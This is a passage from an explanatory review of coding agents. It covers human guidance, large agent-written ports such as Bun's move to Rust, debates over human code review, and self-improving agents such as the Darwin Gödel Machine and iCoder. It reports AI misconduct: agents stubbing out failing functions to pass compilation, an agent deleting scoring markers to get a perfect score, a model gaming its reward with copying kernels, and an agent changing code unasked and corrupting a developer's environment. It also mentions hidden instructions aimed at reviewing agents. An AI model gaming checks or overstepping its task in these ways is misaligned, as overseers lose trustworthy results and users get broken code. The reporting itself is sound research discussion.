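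Plans and diagnoses can save an agent from a long search in the wrong direction. LongCLI-Bench's human plans improved the results in a single pass, and the instruction about the ground in Blender ended a cycle that accurate comments had not. In both experiments the content of the help mattered, but neither tested whether a model could have supplied it. A second model that could inspect the script's collision checks might have found the fault with the ground.

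Bad guidance can lower scores more than good guidance raises them. In SWE-JOURNEY, the 11 models averaged 54 points higher with the architect than with the non-coder. When the models worked from a full specification, the best and worst differed by only 31 points. The choice of user therefore changed the result more than the choice of model did, although the simulated users were designed to work in different ways.

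Even useful feedback takes a person's time. FeatureLoop's simulated user sent an average of 2.35 error reports per task, and the completion rate rose by 12.5 percentage points, or about 19 reports for each additional completed task. A person might make that effort for an important program, but writing a few more automatic tests could take less time if the same kinds of error keep returning.

### What a fair comparison would keep equal

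To isolate the effect of human judgement, an experiment would have to give both arms the same:

- final requirements, in the same words and at the same time;
- model, harness and starting code;
- number of passes, computing budget and rule for stopping;
- test results during the work;
- hidden tests for the final grade, which neither the agent nor the person has seen.

The second arm would add only comments from a person. A third arm could replace these with comments from a language model that has access to the same information. If the person and the model produced equal gains, the benefit would come from a second opinion in general. The researchers would also have to record how long people spent on plans and comments, because an expert might have finished some tasks sooner by writing the code themselves.

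A separate experiment is needed to measure how much an agent gains from being able to ask about missing requirements. Two agents would start from the same vague request, but only one could ask questions. None of the benchmarks with simulated users included this comparison, since their unattended agents always had the complete specification.

Either experiment would need many more runs than LongCLI-Bench had. Claude's best arrangement with human help beat self-correction by 6.7 percentage points. Researchers would need about 850 independent runs per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the 5% significance level. Comparing the arms on the same tasks would reduce that number, but if researchers only repeated the same 20 tasks many times, the conclusion would still depend on those tasks.

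## Evidence from real software projects

Unlike researchers running a benchmark, developers on a real project decide as they go what the agent knows and when it has to stop, and part of the specification often exists only in their heads. Evidence from real projects is harder to interpret because several things change at once, but it covers work that lasts for months and code that people depend on.

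### Developers working with an agent

In early 2025, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues watched 19 Microsoft developers use the coding agent in the editor Cursor, which ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet (*Sharp Tools*, 2025). In sessions of about an hour, they worked on open issues (unresolved bug reports and feature requests) in projects they had contributed to before. The developers attempted 33 issues but dropped four for outside reasons, such as doubting that the issue was valid. They resolved 16 of the other 29, or 55%.

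Success varied with how the developers worked:

| What the developer did | Resolved when they did this | Resolved when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Split the issue into steps instead of handing it over whole | 83% | 38% |
| Gave the agent their own knowledge of the code | 14 of 22 | 2 of 7 |
| Wrote some of the code | 11 of 14 | 5 of 15 |
| Tested or debugged by hand | 10 of 19 | 6 of 10 |

With so few issues, chance could explain some of these differences. If giving the agent knowledge made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of doing so would still appear about 12% of the time. For writing code, the figure is about 2%. Both calculations treat the issues as independent, although some developers worked on more than one.

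Even a real difference would not prove that the help caused the success. A developer who already understands the fix can split it into steps, tell the agent what it needs to know and write part of the code, and might have resolved the issue anyway. The study had no arm in which the agent worked alone.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that developers should not be "human routers" who only pass error messages to the agent. Manual testing, which mostly produces such messages, was not associated with success. This fits the fix-and-break model, because an agent can run tests itself but can't look up what only the developer knows.

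Some of the agent's actions did harm. It changed code after 38% of the prompts that had not asked for any change. In one session it deleted a test log that the developer was reading by starting new tests. Another developer gave up on an issue after the agent's commands corrupted the working environment. The agent also undid changes too readily when a developer called them wrong, so a mistaken comment could have removed correct code. One developer avoided this by asking whether a change could have negative consequences instead of giving orders. That developer resolved the issue and found unnecessary checks in the existing code.

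Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now obsolete, and most participants had never used an agent like this. Logs of everyday use show how supervision changes with practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped. The longest 0.1% of these stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

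New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it about 750 times. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from checking every action in advance to stepping in when something looked wrong. The logs can't show whether stepping in improved the code. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* reports that single Codex runs regularly spend more than six hours on one task, often overnight.

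In METR's 2025 trial, the best-known experiment with developers, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks, and METR chose at random which tasks allowed AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected to be 24% faster. METR's 2026 follow-up estimated that developers from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI than without it, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower. Some developers withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, so the true gain may be larger. Neither trial tested AI working without people, so they can't show what a person adds to an agent.

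### A record that includes the failures

Most reports from real projects describe a single success, but Microsoft has also described a long experiment on dotnet/runtime, the core of its .NET programming platform, which has millions of lines of code. According to daily.dev's *Ten months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet runtime*, GitHub's agent produced 878 pull requests there in ten months, and the team merged 535 of them (61%). The team gives a higher success rate of 67.9%, presumably because it leaves out about 90 requests that were still open.

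The agent succeeded most often at removing and cleaning up code (84.7%) and least often at improving performance (54.5%). This seems to conflict with the results from unattended search, where speed was one of the easiest qualities to improve. But specialists have tuned .NET for years, so it may have few easy savings left. Reviewers also consider more than a benchmark score when they decide whether to merge a change.

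The agent's success rate rose from 41.7% to about 71% after the team gave it proper setup instructions, though better models may also have contributed over the ten months. Almost two thirds of the lines the agent added were tests. The team warned that such tests can treat incorrect behaviour as correct, which would make the bug harder to fix later. It also found that reviewing code had replaced writing it as the main bottleneck.

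### Five very large projects

In 2026, companies reported several projects in which agents wrote far more code than any benchmark requires:

| Project | Size | Time | What the agents could check against | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's C compiler | About 100,000 lines | Two weeks | An established compiler and public test suites | The goal, the harness and the tests |
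| Cursor's web browser | More than 1 million lines | About a week | Published web standards | The goal and the division of work among agents |
| Bun's move to Rust | 535,000 lines of old code | 11 days | The old program and about 60,000 tests | The method, the porting rules, corrections to the loop and the decision to merge |
| Copilot runtime's move to Rust | More than 800,000 lines of new code | 14.5 weeks | The old program and automated tests | A gradual plan and human review |
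| Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | A complete formal proof | 11 days | A proof checker and the published human proof | Direction by one researcher |

The compiler project came closest to an unattended loop. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini describes 16 agents that worked in parallel and chose their own next tasks. Test programs let each agent work on a different fault, but this stopped working when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, because every agent hit the same bug. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC, the established compiler, and a random selection with the new one. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve the files the new compiler had handled, so the agents could again work on different faults.

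The finished compiler could build Linux for three types of processor. But the programs it produced ran slower than those GCC produced with optimisation switched off, and late in the project, new features and fixes often broke code that had worked. Zhao and colleagues found that the compiler also accepted some invalid programs.

Cursor's agents wrote a million lines of code for a browser in a week. Some agents planned, others wrote code, and a judge agent decided whether to continue. The browser could display simple pages, but developers who tried the published code soon afterwards reported that they couldn't compile it. Cursor then repaired the build. The line count doesn't measure how well the browser works.

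*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the Fermat project, in which dozens of agents wrote a proof that a computer could check line by line. A proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from the rules, so its rate of false acceptances, *f*, is close to zero. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. That is easy for Fermat's theorem, which is only the claim that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. It is harder to confirm that a formal specification is right for a compiler or a browser, because neither has one that short.

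### How the Bun port worked

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its developers wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused many crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, explains how he moved the program from one language to the other:

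1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a written guide.
2. Agents tried the method on three of the 1,448 files.
3. Up to 64 agents then translated the rest. Two other agents reviewed each change, with instructions to look for reasons why it was wrong.
4. The agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors.
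5. They then worked through the failing tests. In the two days after the first full test run, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23.
6. When every test passed on all six platforms, Sumner checked that the tests were really running, tried the program himself and merged the code.

The tests were written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript that Bun runs, so the agents could use them unchanged on the new version. The reviewing agents caught bugs that the compiler had missed. In one case, the new code would have released a piece of memory while another part of the program was still using it, and then released it a second time.

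For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the output and had Claude change the loop when something went wrong. When he told the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty ones. Compilers accept empty functions, so the feedback at that stage rewarded the shortcut. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. Failing tests would probably have revealed many of the empty functions later, but fixing them then would have taken more work. Sumner was on the loop, in Morris's terms, because he mostly corrected the process that produced the code rather than the code itself.

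Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says that a rewrite of that size was unaffordable before agents. GitHub's team replaced its old code gradually, whereas Sumner had replaced Bun's all at once. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), a connecting layer let the old TypeScript and new Rust code work together, and the team kept publishing releases during the move. The port took 128 pull requests, which humans reviewed. If these contained all the new code, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each, and few reviewers could check that much line by line.

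The models cost little for projects of this size. Carlini spent just under $20,000, and Sumner puts the Bun port at about $165,000 at list prices. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that headlines about the Copilot port mentioned $120,000 and a single engineer. These figures work out to roughly 15 to 21 cents per line of finished code, excluding salaries and the cost of building the original programs and tests.

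### What happens without a reference

All five projects had an external check that could expose the agents' mistakes. For a port, the old program is an especially useful check because it can settle almost any question about what the new one should do. A port also needs few new requirements, so success at porting is weak evidence that agents could design a comparable program for users who are still deciding what they want.

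The software developer Paul Dix, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks this objection undervalues the Bun port. Dix argues that agents can produce and refine highly complex software if someone can "build a verification system and give proper direction". This is a reasonable reply to people who think agents can't handle large programs, but it depends on someone providing the verification and direction, which may be most of the work for a new product.

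OpenAI's product is a useful test because it started from an empty repository in August 2025. *Harness Engineering*, a summary of OpenAI's account, says Codex wrote about a million lines in five months and people wrote none. The agents could query the running program's logs and measurements, restart it and test its interface, so they had feedback even without an older version to copy.

They also had a team of three engineers, later seven, who specified what to build, designed the agents' environment and built the feedback loops. The team completed about 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, which suggests that the engineers directed the agents frequently rather than leaving them to one long unattended run. The team estimates that the project took a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand, but no second team built the product by hand for comparison.

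The game from *Harness-of-Harness* had neither a reference program nor continuing human direction, and it still had 16 known issues after 70 rounds. A reference program is therefore not needed to produce a lot of working code. Without one, either people must keep supplying the specification or the agents must work from a fixed description, with weaker evidence that the result is correct.

### Defects and upkeep after the Bun port

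By July 2026, Bun's team had found and fixed 19 regressions from the port. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig code added a file to a list inside an assertion, a check that a condition is true. Rust leaves the corresponding assertion out of release builds, so the file was never added in those builds. Debug builds worked, but in the released version some web pages stopped updating properly during development.

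Another regression came from a temporary value that the agents had left in place. It cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects exceeded. Two reviewing agents and a test suite with more than a million checks failed to catch the error, even though a comment in the code described the value as a stand-in.

The stable release came out on August 20, 14 weeks after the merge (Bun, 2026). Before July, the team had completed 11 rounds of security review with Anthropic's tools and started continuous testing with random inputs. The 11 days were therefore the time needed to pass the tests, not to prepare a finished release. The release also included many new features, so the port did not account for all of the 14 weeks.

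People outside the team have found benefits. Claude Code began using the new version of Bun in June, which Willison confirmed by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy. Prisma, which runs Bun on its servers, reports a comparison of the old and new versions using the same script. The old version's memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 repetitions, while the new version's stayed at about 118 megabytes or less through 4,096. The new version also recovered from a database problem that had reliably stalled the old one.

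The counts of later fixes don't show whether the Rust code needs more upkeep than the Zig code did. *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026) lists 36 security fixes in the week of the merge, and Bun says version 1.4.1 fixed 202 issues. Some of those faults may have existed in the Zig version, and others may come from new features.

Sumner says the new code feels very similar to the old, because the agents translated it closely instead of redesigning it. This should help developers who already know Bun, but it also means the port provides little evidence of whether agents can design a maintainable program. About 4% of the Rust code was in `unsafe` blocks, where the compiler can't guarantee memory safety, and the team planned to reduce that share.

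In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, doubts the quality of Sumner's earlier work. Kelley recalls Sumner as a newcomer who moved fast and took on problems he was not yet equipped to solve, with mediocre results. If Bun contained many avoidable faults, any careful second pass might have removed some of them, whoever did it and in whatever language.

All the companies behind the five projects sell coding agents or models, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Companies have little reason to publicise a port that they abandoned, so such reports may leave out many unsuccessful attempts. For comparison, the dotnet/runtime team did not merge about a third of the agent's finished pull requests, even though most were far smaller jobs than a port.

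None of the five projects had a comparison group either. Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, but nobody tried it. Nobody repeated the port with the same model and tests but without a person adjusting the loop, so we don't know how much Sumner's corrections helped. The projects show that agents can carry out long series of changes on large programs. They are much weaker evidence about how often such projects succeed, or how little guidance they need.

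### The case against human review

If agents write thousands of lines of code a day, people may no longer be able to read them all. Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that people should stop trying, because agents can serve the four main purposes of review faster and more cheaply: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. An agent can read the full files, the tests and the history of each function along with the change, then fix the problems it finds and rerun the tests. It can also write explanations for the team, which may be more useful than a busy colleague's comments.

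On this view, having people review code that agents wrote is the worst arrangement. The code looks plausible, the tests pass, and careful reading takes too long, so the reviewer approves it without a real check. Agents also produce more changes than people did, but reviewers have no more hours. Developers at large organisations already spend 10% to 15% of their time on review, and as the queue grows, each review becomes more of a formality. The shift in the bottleneck at dotnet/runtime and the size of the pull requests in the Copilot port both support this part of the argument.

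Monperrus proposes that an independent agent check every change. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which the law requires a responsible person. Several agents would have to agree, to guard against missed defects. Monperrus admits that nobody has a complete defence against attackers who hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code they submit.

The evidence that agents can replace reviewers is weaker than the evidence that reviewers are overloaded. Monperrus relies partly on SWE-bench scores above 80%, but METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Agreement among several agents is also limited evidence that code is correct, because the model judges in Iyengar's data often accepted the same wrong answers to mathematics problems. Full reviewing agents may make fewer such errors on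 code because, unlike those judges, they can run programs and examine a whole project.

### The case for keeping people involved

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, argue that researchers have concentrated too much on agents that work alone. As agents get better at producing code, more of the remaining difficulty lies in understanding what users want and giving them ways to redirect the work and judge the result. Agents also need to remember a user's preferences between sessions. Benchmarks that score only finished tasks measure almost none of these abilities.

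Wang, Yang and colleagues define verifiability as the expected agreement between a person's verdict on an output and its true quality:

*V* = E[*A*(*s*, *y*)]

Here *s* is the person's judgement, *y* is the correct one, *A* measures how well they agree, and E is the average over tasks. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 60% to 80%, but its changes become so long that users correctly judge only 70% of them instead of 90%. Users then misjudge three times as many of its changes, even though the agent is better at the task. The paper shows that agents' fixes on SWE-bench Verified are consistently longer than the reference fixes, even as success rates rise. Tests don't necessarily help, because when an agent writes both the code and the tests, the user has to check whether the tests check for the right requirement.

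Wang, Yang and colleagues argue that people will still be needed as agents improve, because more capable agents take on larger tasks, and larger tasks involve more decisions. Many of these decisions depend on personal taste, an organisation's needs or information that only one person has. People would then spend less time writing code and more time specifying and evaluating it. FeatureLoop supports this argument, since many of its later requirements depended on new information.

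A second objection is that studies with people cost too much. The paper suggests using simulated users and computed measures of code quality, such as cyclomatic complexity. Later results make both look less dependable. Scores in SWE-Interact depended on which model played the user, and erosion, which is based on cyclomatic complexity, barely predicted later success in SlopCodeBench.

Wang, Yang and colleagues argue that training agents only to work alone will not make them good collaborators. They disagree with those who would have researchers concentrate on capability and leave the interaction to product designers. They cite the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, where adding human preferences to the training changed what the model was useful for.

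### Where the two positions differ

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wang, Yang and colleagues want agents to offer evidence that suits the user, such as a preview of a web page or a summary of how a program handled missing data, and they don't argue that people should read every line of code. Monperrus expects developers to become "specifiers" but still wants human oversight where correctness depends on requirements that no agent has.

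They disagree mainly about how common those cases are. Monperrus considers most commits routine enough for an agent to approve. Wang, Yang and colleagues describe ordinary programming as work in which goals keep changing and people keep stepping in. The answer probably depends on the project. Monperrus's view fits a port like Bun's better, because the old program already contains nearly all the requirements. A new product whose users are still deciding what they want is closer to what Wang, Yang and colleagues describe.

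They also differ on whether a person can still judge what an agent produces. The maintainers in METR's study found many faults that tests had missed, so careful human review can add to automatic checks. But they reviewed individual fixes, not pull requests with thousands of lines, and no agent reviewed the same fixes for comparison. To settle the question, people and agents would have to review the same changes independently, and researchers would have to follow the merged code long enough to see which faults each had missed.

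## Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent's harness is an ordinary program, so an agent that can revise other people's code can also revise the code that runs it. The usual loop has four steps:

1. The loop picks a parent from the versions of the agent it has kept.
2. The parent edits a copy of its own harness, guided by records of tasks it failed. For example, it might add a tool that replaces a few lines of a file instead of the whole file.
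3. An evaluation program runs the edited copy on a coding benchmark and counts the tasks it solves.
4. The loop keeps the copy as a possible parent if it is good enough, and returns to step 1.

This resembles evolutionary program search, except that the program being improved also writes the next change. A better file-editing tool, for example, helps the agent solve benchmark tasks and should also help it edit its own code. The main question about these systems is how much that second effect matters.

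### What can change, and how to test for recursion

A self-improving system can change its harness, the weights of its model (the numbers a model learns in training), or the procedure that produces the changes. Harness changes take few resources and are easy to inspect, but the model still limits what the agent can do. Weight changes stay with the model in any harness. Dream-RSI, described in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), changes only the procedure. It revises its rules for exploring possible solutions and leaves the coding agent unchanged. HELIX and SIA, both cited in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026), update the harness and the weights together.

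A better agent is not necessarily better at producing the next one, so recursive self-improvement depends on the procedure that produces each new version. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes that a new version shows a recursive gain if it can achieve a further improvement comparable to the last one with strictly less work, or a greater improvement with the same resources. Suppose version one spends $1,000 to produce version two, which solves ten more tasks out of 100. Version two passes this test if it can produce a version that solves another ten for less than $1,000, or more than another ten for $1,000. Version one must also have contributed to producing version two, and recursive improvement requires such gains over several generations.

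A system could fail this test even though its procedure had improved, because the remaining tasks are usually harder. Chen, Zhu and Zheng's swap test avoids this problem because both procedures start from the same system. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) writes the condition for a better procedure as

*J*(*P*′(*L*₀)) > *J*(*P*(*L*₀))

where *P* is the old procedure, *P*′ is the new one, *L*₀ is the shared starting system and *J* measures how well the resulting system performs.

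### STOP and the Self-Improving Coding Agent

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. For a coding agent, however, nobody can prove in advance that a change such as a new search tool will improve the agent's performance.

In 2023, Zelikman and colleagues published the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), which relied on trials to improve code. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) explains that STOP began with a program that used a language model to search for better versions of other programs, and then applied that program to itself. STOP therefore changed its improvement procedure from the start, while the model's weights stayed fixed. It worked only on small algorithmic problems, not on arbitrary software.

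Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, applied the loop to a full coding agent, again with fixed models. The best version so far always became the parent of the next one. Each version's score was half benchmark accuracy, a quarter low cost and a quarter speed. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, the agent's success rate on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to a best of 53%. The agent wrote itself tools for editing parts of files and for finding where a program defines a name.

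Later rounds were no more productive than earlier ones. The agent had reached 47% by round nine, and it fell to 27% in round 13 before recovering. Robeyns and colleagues also found that a poor early idea tended to lead to more of the same kind. Much of the early gain came from speed and lower cost. Each task had a five-minute limit, so a faster agent could solve more tasks without programming any better. The 53% was also measured on the same tasks that guided the search.

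In a separate run on mathematics and science questions, the agent improved little. Its reasoning model, o3-mini, scored 87% and 79% on the two sets alone, while the agent system averaged 76%. The harness may have interfered with a model that already reasoned well.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept an archive of every version that could still edit code, so that a weak version could become the ancestor of a strong one. The chance of choosing agent *i* as a parent is proportional to

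*w*ᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*a*ᵢ − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*ᵢ)

Here *a*ᵢ is the share of tasks the agent solves and *n*ᵢ is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four such children has a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no children has a weight of 0.27, so the loop picks it nearly three times as often. Even an agent that solves only 20% has a weight of about 0.05 if it has no children. The best agent on SWE-bench came from a line in which two versions scored below their parents.

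Each run had 80 rounds. In each round, OpenAI's o1 read a parent agent's logs and proposed one general improvement, which the parent carried out using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each new agent was tested on ten tasks, then on 50 more if it could still edit code. The strongest SWE-bench agents were tested on another 140. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

The starting agent solved 20% of the SWE-bench tasks and 14% of a subset of Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The table compares the best agent from the full system with the best agents from three reduced versions.

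| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best SWE-bench agent nearly matched a leading human-designed open-source agent, which solved 51% of the same 200 tasks.

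The comparison with a fixed starting agent is the most relevant evidence on recursive improvement. With self-modification, 41 of the 80 new agents could still edit code, compared with 26 when the starting agent made every change. The modified agents seem to have been better at producing working successors. However, the two systems worked on different parent agents, and the full system cost more than twice the roughly $10,000 spent on the reduced one. The results don't show whether a late version could achieve a given gain with less work than an early one. The researchers report repeat runs only for Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

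Some of the gains carried over to other models and another benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. With o3-mini, it scored 33.0%, compared with 23.0%. The same agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's result, although Polyglot had not been used to develop it.

The agent that evolved on Polyglot transferred much less well to other models. It had used o3-mini for the exercises. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, it scored 33.3%, against 32.0% for the starting agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the difference was 1.2 points. Most of its changes may have dealt with weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

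The system also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. This harness change is useful, but it uses more computation per task, and a person could get some of the same benefit by running the starting agent several times.

People chose the benchmarks, and o1 could read a task's hidden tests when it diagnosed a failure on that task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign that the agents had memorised answers. But in a smaller experiment on agents that falsely claimed to have used tools, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect such claims.

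### Judging a parent by its descendants

A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that an agent will produce good successors. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) call this the metaproductivity–performance mismatch in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, and they judge an agent by its descendants' benchmark scores. Suppose one agent solves 45% of tasks and its children solve 42% and 43%, while another solves 38% and its children solve 46% and 50%. A search based only on each agent's own score would favour the first agent, but the descendants' scores suggest that it is better to extend the second agent's line.

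Reported scores have risen. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% on a set of 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and a later system reached 78.3% with the newer model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. But the systems used different models, so the scores can't show which search method works best.

Other successors include *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) and *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), in which an agent may rewrite all of its harness's source code while the model stays frozen. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-agent changes its own tools while working on a software problem, rather than waiting for a benchmark round to finish.

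### An improver that can edit itself

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a step written by people turned failures into instructions for the next change, and the agents could not alter that step. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single editable program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the whole program, including itself.

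During runs on judging research papers and designing rewards for simulated robots, the meta agents added a record of past scores and a memory for lessons. In one entry, an agent wrote that its accuracy at judging papers had fallen from 61% to 52% because an earlier correction had gone too far, and it set out a new approach.

The researchers then tested whether these meta agents had become better at improving agents in general. They froze each one and gave it 50 rounds to produce an agent that could grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The table gives the median gain in accuracy over five runs.

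| Meta agent | Task agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0 points |
| Original | Evolved | 10 points |
| Evolved | Original | 62 points |
| Evolved | Evolved | 63 points |

The original and evolved meta agents both started from the original task agent and had the same number of rounds, so comparing them is close to a swap test. The result is strong evidence that the system had become better at improving agents, on a task it had not practised. But the original task agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and the original meta agent usually failed to fix even that. Some of the evolved meta agents' advantage may therefore come from getting past basic obstacles.

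The advantage almost disappeared in longer runs where the meta agents could keep changing. After 200 rounds, hyperagents from the earlier runs reached 64% and those that started from scratch reached 61%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Five runs are too few to rule out a small lasting benefit, but these results don't show that the gains compound.

Letting agents also rewrite the procedure that improves them brought no clear benefit on coding. Hyperagents rose from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. People still chose the tasks, the scoring and the rule for selecting which agents to build on, and the underlying models were not retrained. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they have not shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

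Wu, Xu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the whole field in their September 2026 paper, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*. They found that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further changes, but that no study has established unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement.

### Equal budgets and unfamiliar tasks

A loop that revises a harness also makes many attempts at the benchmark, and extra attempts alone raise scores. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of revising the harness from the effect of extra attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Each method had a budget of five attempts per task. The table gives average success rates for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

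| Use of the five attempts | Without test results | At least one success, with test results |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Revising the solution | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Revising one harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Revising the harness separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

A single attempt with the original harness succeeded about 68% of the time. Revising a shared harness was the worst use of the budget in both settings, and without test results it did slightly worse than a single attempt.

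The researchers also evolved a harness on 45 tasks, used ten more to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average success rate on those 34 was 63.2% before and after evolution. This is a reason to doubt that gains reported on the tasks that guided a search will carry over to new tasks. But the experiment used only one method of harness evolution and five rounds per run, so it doesn't show that a search as long as the Darwin Gödel Machine's would also fail. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench agent did improve on a separate benchmark, although there was no equal-budget comparison.

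Revising the harness worked much better on long, unfamiliar games. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where an agent must discover the rules by playing, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it revised only its approach and 77.5 when it could also revise its harness. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote tools to compare successive images and track routes. On five other games, the average gains were smaller, at 6.4 points for Opus 4.8 and 3.9 for GPT-5.4.

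These comparisons used equal budgets, so extra attempts don't explain the gains. Rewriting the harness probably helped more in the games because they rewarded new tools and gave detailed feedback, while the starting harness already had nearly everything it needed for short terminal tasks. But each harness served only one game, so the result shows adaptation to a single problem rather than a generally better agent.

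### The model that an agent trained

*iCoder-27B* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, directed the further training of another model, Qwen3.6-27B, to produce iCoder-27B. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, this project changed a model's weights. The team included Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company DP Technology. On 1 September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 covered the project in *AI到底能不能自己造AI？* (2026), announcing in the headline that someone had settled whether AI can build AI.

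The new model specialises in circuit descriptions and GPU kernels, where programs can check the results. It scored 68.0 on RTLLM, a circuit design benchmark, compared with 49.6 for the original Qwen model and 66.0 for GPT-5.5. On one set of kernel tasks, it produced 74 correct kernels, up from 28. It still trailed some proprietary models on more complex circuit tasks.

People supplied the objective, the sequence of training stages, the approved data sources, a way to check answers and reusable training code. The agent built the training tasks, chose the experiments, diagnosed failures and revised the training methods. Some of the new ability also came from a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. 机器之心 reports that the first training stage used 28,952 verified solutions from that model to problems that Qwen had failed four times in a row. The gain over Qwen therefore combines the effects of the human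 recipe, the larger model's solutions and the agent's decisions, and we can't tell from it how much the agent's decisions added.

The agent had to solve substantial problems. One training method made the model repeat its reasoning at length without producing code, so the agent redesigned the method to let test results determine the direction of learning. Later, the model learned to game its reward with kernels that called the reference library or simply copied their input to their output, so the agent changed the reward to require real computation. It was free to close such loopholes, but people had barred it from weakening the approved standard of correctness.

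iCoder is good evidence that an agent can manage a long training project within limits that people set. It is not an example of recursive self-improvement, because GPT-5.6 Sol did not change and the project did not test whether iCoder could train a better successor. Yang, Lyu and colleagues say themselves that they do not claim a fully closed loop. They describe the project as an intermediate step, meant to find out how little human involvement such work requires.

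## Tests of unattended AI research

Unattended AI research is a demanding test of self-directed code improvement because a researcher often begins with only a question, and answering it mostly means changing code, running it and interpreting the results. By contrast, people gave the agent that trained iCoder a recipe and a way to check answers.

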